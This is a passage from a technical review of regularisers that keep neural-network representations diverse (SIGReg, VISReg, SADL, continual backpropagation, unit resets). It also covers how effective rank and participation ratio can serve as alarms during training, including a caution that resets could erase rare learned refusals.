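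LeJEPA pushes embeddings toward the Gaussian with a penalty called SIGReg. At each step it projects the batch onto random directions, typically about a thousand, and compares each set of projected values with a standard normal distribution. For a direction a, the penalty is

N ∫ w(t) |φₐ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt,

where N is the batch size, φₐ(t) is the average of e^(i t a·z) over the embeddings z, and w(t) is a weighting function. The term e^(−t²/2) is the value that φₐ(t) would have for a standard normal. If the projections onto every direction are standard normal, the whole cloud must be an isotropic Gaussian. The full loss is λ times this penalty plus 1 − λ times the squared distance between copies of the same image, and Balestriero and LeCun recommend starting with λ = 0.05. Their largest reported ImageNet accuracy with a frozen model is 79%.

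SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. Das and Chaudhari constructed batches of 256 vectors that used only 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to minimize the penalty. All of these batches passed as an isotropic Gaussian at the usual 5% threshold, as did 90% of batches that used only 32 dimensions. Larger batches made the test stricter, but testing along more random directions did not. The 48-dimensional batches are hard to detect because of sampling error, since 256 draws from a true 64-dimensional isotropic Gaussian have a participation ratio of only about 51. In a real training run on small images, the participation ratio of LeJEPA's 64-dimensional embeddings was 22.6 at epoch 40 and only 40.0 at epoch 200.

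Das and Chaudhari also tested whether the Gaussian is the right target. In an isotropic Gaussian, the vectors' directions are uniform, their lengths follow a known distribution, and length is independent of direction. They wrote a separate penalty for each property. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, with three seeds per method, accuracy was 78.92% with SIGReg, 79.98% with all three penalties and 81.00% with only the first two. They explain that the vectors for copies of an ambiguous image are hard to match, and shortening those vectors reduces the mismatch, so length should depend on direction.

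Dropping one penalty and keeping the rest is a good control, but the result is evidence against the exact Gaussian shape, not against high rank. Das and Chaudhari prove that satisfying the other two penalties keeps every eigenvalue of the uncentred covariance within 2/√d of 1, so the spectrum stays nearly flat. On the small images, the version with the penalty dropped had a participation ratio of 49 to 53, well above LeJEPA's.

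*VISReg* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) addresses a different weakness: SIGReg's gradient fades as the embeddings shrink toward a single point, when the model most needs correcting. VISReg therefore uses separate penalties for the spread of the embeddings and the shape of their distribution. The spread penalty keeps each coordinate's standard deviation near 1. On a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few examples, accuracy was 32.0% with SIGReg, 33.1% with VICReg and 32.1% with VISReg. Giving the shape penalty more weight raised VISReg's accuracy to 35.1%. On galaxy photographs, the three methods were within one point of each other.

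Spreading embeddings over more dimensions can also improve results on one task and worsen them on another. When Wu and colleagues widened the embeddings from 64 to 512 dimensions, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 75.3% to 80.4%, but the score for outlining objects in a scene fell from 30.1 to 28.9. In one set of LeJEPA runs, widening them from 64 to 1,024 dimensions lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.3% to 73.7%.

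### Penalising only a shortfall

A projector's output can vary substantially across inputs even when the encoder's output varies little. In the world models that Sun and colleagues trained with SIGReg, differences between inputs made up 30% to 42% of the squared length of the projector's output after one epoch, but only 3% to 5% of the encoder's. The projector subtracts the batch average, so no loss computed from its output can reduce the part of the encoder's vectors that all inputs share.

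Their remedy, SADL, keeps the original loss and adds a penalty on the encoder,

[max(0, ln(q / k))]².

Here k is the smaller of two scores, one for how varied the encoder's representations are and one for how much of that variation reaches the projector's output. The value q combines how varied that output is with how well it satisfies its own penalty. Once k reaches q, the new penalty is zero and the encoder can specialise.

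Adding SADL to a model called INTACT raised its encoder's effective rank after one epoch from 14.8 to 52.5 and its success on control tasks from 45.8% to 95.4%, with the architecture and original penalty unchanged. This is one of the largest reported benefits of a diversity penalty. However, the higher rank may not have caused the improvement, because the share of squared length that differs between inputs also rose, from about 5% to 98%.

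Sun and colleagues also tried a permanent penalty that used the same score for variation. At its best strength, it matched SADL's 95.3% success. But weak settings led to collapse or degradation, and strong ones produced what they call over-regularised models. Across five strengths, success fell as low as 25% with the permanent penalty but only to 91% with SADL. This comparison slightly favours SADL because the two methods were tested over different ranges of strengths.

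A VICReg-style variance and covariance penalty on the encoder, also permanent, reached 94.8% with no failed runs. Most of the improvement may therefore come from applying a suitable penalty to the right layer, whether or not the penalty is later switched off.

### Feature regularisation and resets

Reinforcement learning researchers have tried similar penalties to preserve plasticity. The most direct one, from the deep Q-network study by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, adds

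σ_max² − σ_min²

to the loss, where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the features. It helped agents that learned from recordings but lowered the median score of agents that gathered their own data.

Other methods preserve features indirectly. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney gave the network extra outputs gᵢ and penalised

Σᵢ (gᵢ(x; θ) − β gᵢ(x; θ₀))²,

where θ₀ are the initial weights, θ the current ones and β a fixed scale. The initial outputs differ between game states in arbitrary ways, so the hidden layers have to keep enough features to reproduce them, even if nearly every reward is zero. Moalla and colleagues instead penalised how far the last hidden layer's features moved during each round of PPO updates, which made collapses in performance less severe. Both methods tie the network to an earlier version of itself, so too strong a penalty could prevent it from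 learning new features.

Resetting unused units is more drastic. At regular intervals, the algorithm finds units that are far less active on average than the rest of their layer. It replaces their incoming weights with random ones so that they respond to inputs again, and sets their outgoing weights to zero so that they don't affect the network's output at first.

Continual backpropagation, from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, makes this a continuous process. It keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness,

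uᵢ ← η uᵢ + (1 − η) |hᵢ| Σₖ |wᵢₖ|,

where hᵢ is the unit's activation, wᵢₖ are its outgoing weights and η sets how slowly the estimate changes. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if later units ignore it. The algorithm replaces the lowest-scoring units at a very low rate. With 1,000 eligible units and a rate of one in 10,000 per step, it replaces one unit every ten steps. A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so its score is also zero, and the algorithm has to protect it from replacement until it has had time to learn.

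Networks trained with resets kept their ability to learn over thousands of ImageNet tasks. Resets also remove dead units, which are one cause of falling feature rank. But resets may help because they make units trainable again, rather than because they add feature directions. Adding random features to Rainbow's last layer hardly changed its scores.

Resetting a unit erases whatever it had learned. A unit that responds to one input in a thousand has a thousandth of the average activity of a unit that responds just as strongly to every input. If the rare input is a dangerous request that the model has learned to refuse, the unit might be one of the most important in the layer. Anyone using resets on a language model should therefore test rare behaviours before and after.

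### Remedies in language-model post-training

Liu and colleagues propose four methods for language models that go through several fine-tuning stages: replay, a short refresh stage on general instructions, a diversity penalty and a penalty on overlapping updates. Replay mixes general text or data from earlier stages into the current one. They suggest 5%, 10% or 20% replay with the total number of tokens fixed, so 10% replay means 10% less training on the new skill. Replay pushes gradient descent to maintain directions that the new task doesn't use.

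Their diversity penalty acts on the hidden states themselves. For m centred token vectors from a batch, it is the average squared cosine similarity,

L_cos = Σ cos²(hᵢ, hⱼ) / (m(m − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j.

This penalty is almost the inverse of the participation ratio of the same vectors scaled to equal length, so adding it to the loss amounts to maximising the participation ratio. It also treats all pairs the same, including those that should be alike, such as the same word in two nearly identical sentences.

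The overlap penalty discourages each stage from changing the model in the same directions as earlier stages. Liu and colleagues find the k main output directions of each weight update and store them as the columns of a matrix Q. The penalty for stage t is

η Σ ‖Qₜᵀ Q_earlier‖²,

summed over layers, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If each update has one main direction, the term for a layer is the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel updates, 0.25 at 60° and 0 at right angles.

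Their Qwen2.5-1.5B runs give some reason to look at overlap. The overlap divided by k was 0.32 after the mathematics stage and 0.51 after the safety stage, while two random sets of 16 directions in 1,536 dimensions would average about 0.01. The same table lists an overlap of 0.24 after the first stage, which is odd because there was no earlier update to compare with.

None of this shows that the penalties work. Liu and colleagues plot the effects of replay and the two penalties but give no values. Numbers are reported only for the refresh stage, in which effective rank and learning on a future task recovered together. The overlap penalty could also backfire, since in Nakamura's small test network, pushing harder to spread a change over many directions made the learned rule easier to disrupt.

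Liu and colleagues plan the right controls. They would raise LoRA's rank to test whether the overlap penalty only gives the update more usable capacity, and replay data from random domains to test whether the choice of data matters. They also require a remedy to keep most of the new skill, because a model could stay plastic by failing to learn mathematics.

### Why the number should not be maximised

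Suppose a representation has ten informative directions, each with variance 1. Training then adds noise with variance 0.01 in 990 other directions. The model has learned nothing, but every measure rises:

| Measure | Ten informative directions | After adding the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 10 | 20 |
| Participation ratio | 10 | 39 |
| Effective rank | 10 | 197 |
| RankMe (from singular values) | 10 | 882 |
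| 95% count | 10 | 901 |

The noise can also make the model worse. Suppose a developer fits a least-squares readout to 2,000 labelled examples and the representations are Gaussian. If the readout uses d directions, the expected extra error from estimating the weights is d / (1999 − d) times the variance of the noise in the labels. That is about 0.5% with ten directions and 100% with all 1,000. A penalty on large weights would reduce the damage, but the developer would be using it to suppress variation that training did not need to add.

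Gradient descent raises a diversity measure in the easiest way available, which is often to amplify useless variation rather than learn a new distinction. Experiments with real models support this. Training with only the decorrelation term of Barlow Twins produced a useless classifier, and fully whitening a layer made Nassar and colleagues' digit network more fragile. Kakati's encoders lost a readable factor while the RankMe of their embeddings was almost at its maximum.

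Maximising effective rank also makes it a worse diagnostic. In an ordinary run, a fall in effective rank may be evidence about how training is going, but if the loss rewards effective rank, its value mainly reflects the strength of that reward. A developer who uses a diversity penalty therefore needs a different kind of test, such as how well the model learns new tasks.

### Using the number as an alarm

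A more sensible use is to run further tests when diversity falls. The developer compares effective rank and the participation ratio with those of healthy runs and sets the alarm threshold in advance. The threshold should account for the number of comparisons. Two measures, three layers and 100 checkpoints give 600, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would go off about 30 times even if nothing were wrong. Requiring the fall to persist over several checkpoints removes some of these false alarms.

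When a drop in diversity triggers the alarm, the developer should first rule out a measurement problem, for example by recomputing the metric without the first token. The developer should then fine-tune a copy of the model on an unfamiliar task for a fixed number of steps to measure plasticity, and run the model on altered and adversarial inputs to measure brittleness. Misalignment needs its own behavioural tests because diversity is weak evidence about it.

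A rise in measured diversity needs checking too, because the extra directions may not carry usable information. The developer can train linear readouts for known properties, such as the topic of a text or whether a request is harmful, and test them on new inputs. If adding the new directions doesn't improve any readout, they are probably not useful for those properties. The developer should also repeat the process with shuffled labels, a check that Liu and colleagues also list, because a readout with enough directions can fit almost any set of labels.

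Another check uses two paraphrases of every text. The developer computes the covariance between the vectors of the first versions and those of the second, instead of the covariance within one set. Variation that reflects the shared meaning appears in both versions, while other variation tends to cancel out. In the noise example, the participation ratio of this matrix stays close to 10 if the noise is independent between versions and there are enough texts. Paraphrasing also removes differences in style, so this check would miss a loss of stylistic information.

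Some combinations of results suggest a false alarm:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Healthy runs show the same fall at the same step | A normal phase of training |
| The participation ratio falls much more than effective rank | One direction has grown, and the others may be intact |
| The fall disappears without the first token | A massive activation has appeared or grown |
| Rank falls, but readouts and learning on new tasks hold up | The model has discarded variation it didn't need |

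Missed failures are harder to notice because nothing prompts the developer to look. A few cheap measurements at every checkpoint can catch some of them:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rank is steady or rising, but a readout of a known property gets worse | The model has lost one important direction among many |
| Rank is high, but almost no squared length remains after centring | The representations have collapsed, and the number reflects rounding error |
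| The last layer looks healthy, but an earlier one is narrow | A later layer is stretching the little variation that is left |
| Rank is steady, but the average vector has moved a long way | The model's behaviour may have shifted without any loss of directions |

If the tests confirm a problem, the developer can try a remedy on a copy of the checkpoint. A short refresh on general data is a reasonable first choice because it needs no new loss term. A control copy should receive the same number of extra tokens from the current stage, and both copies should then train on the same new task. If the refreshed copy learns the task faster and keeps its newest skill, the refresh was worthwhile, even if effective rank has only partly recovered.
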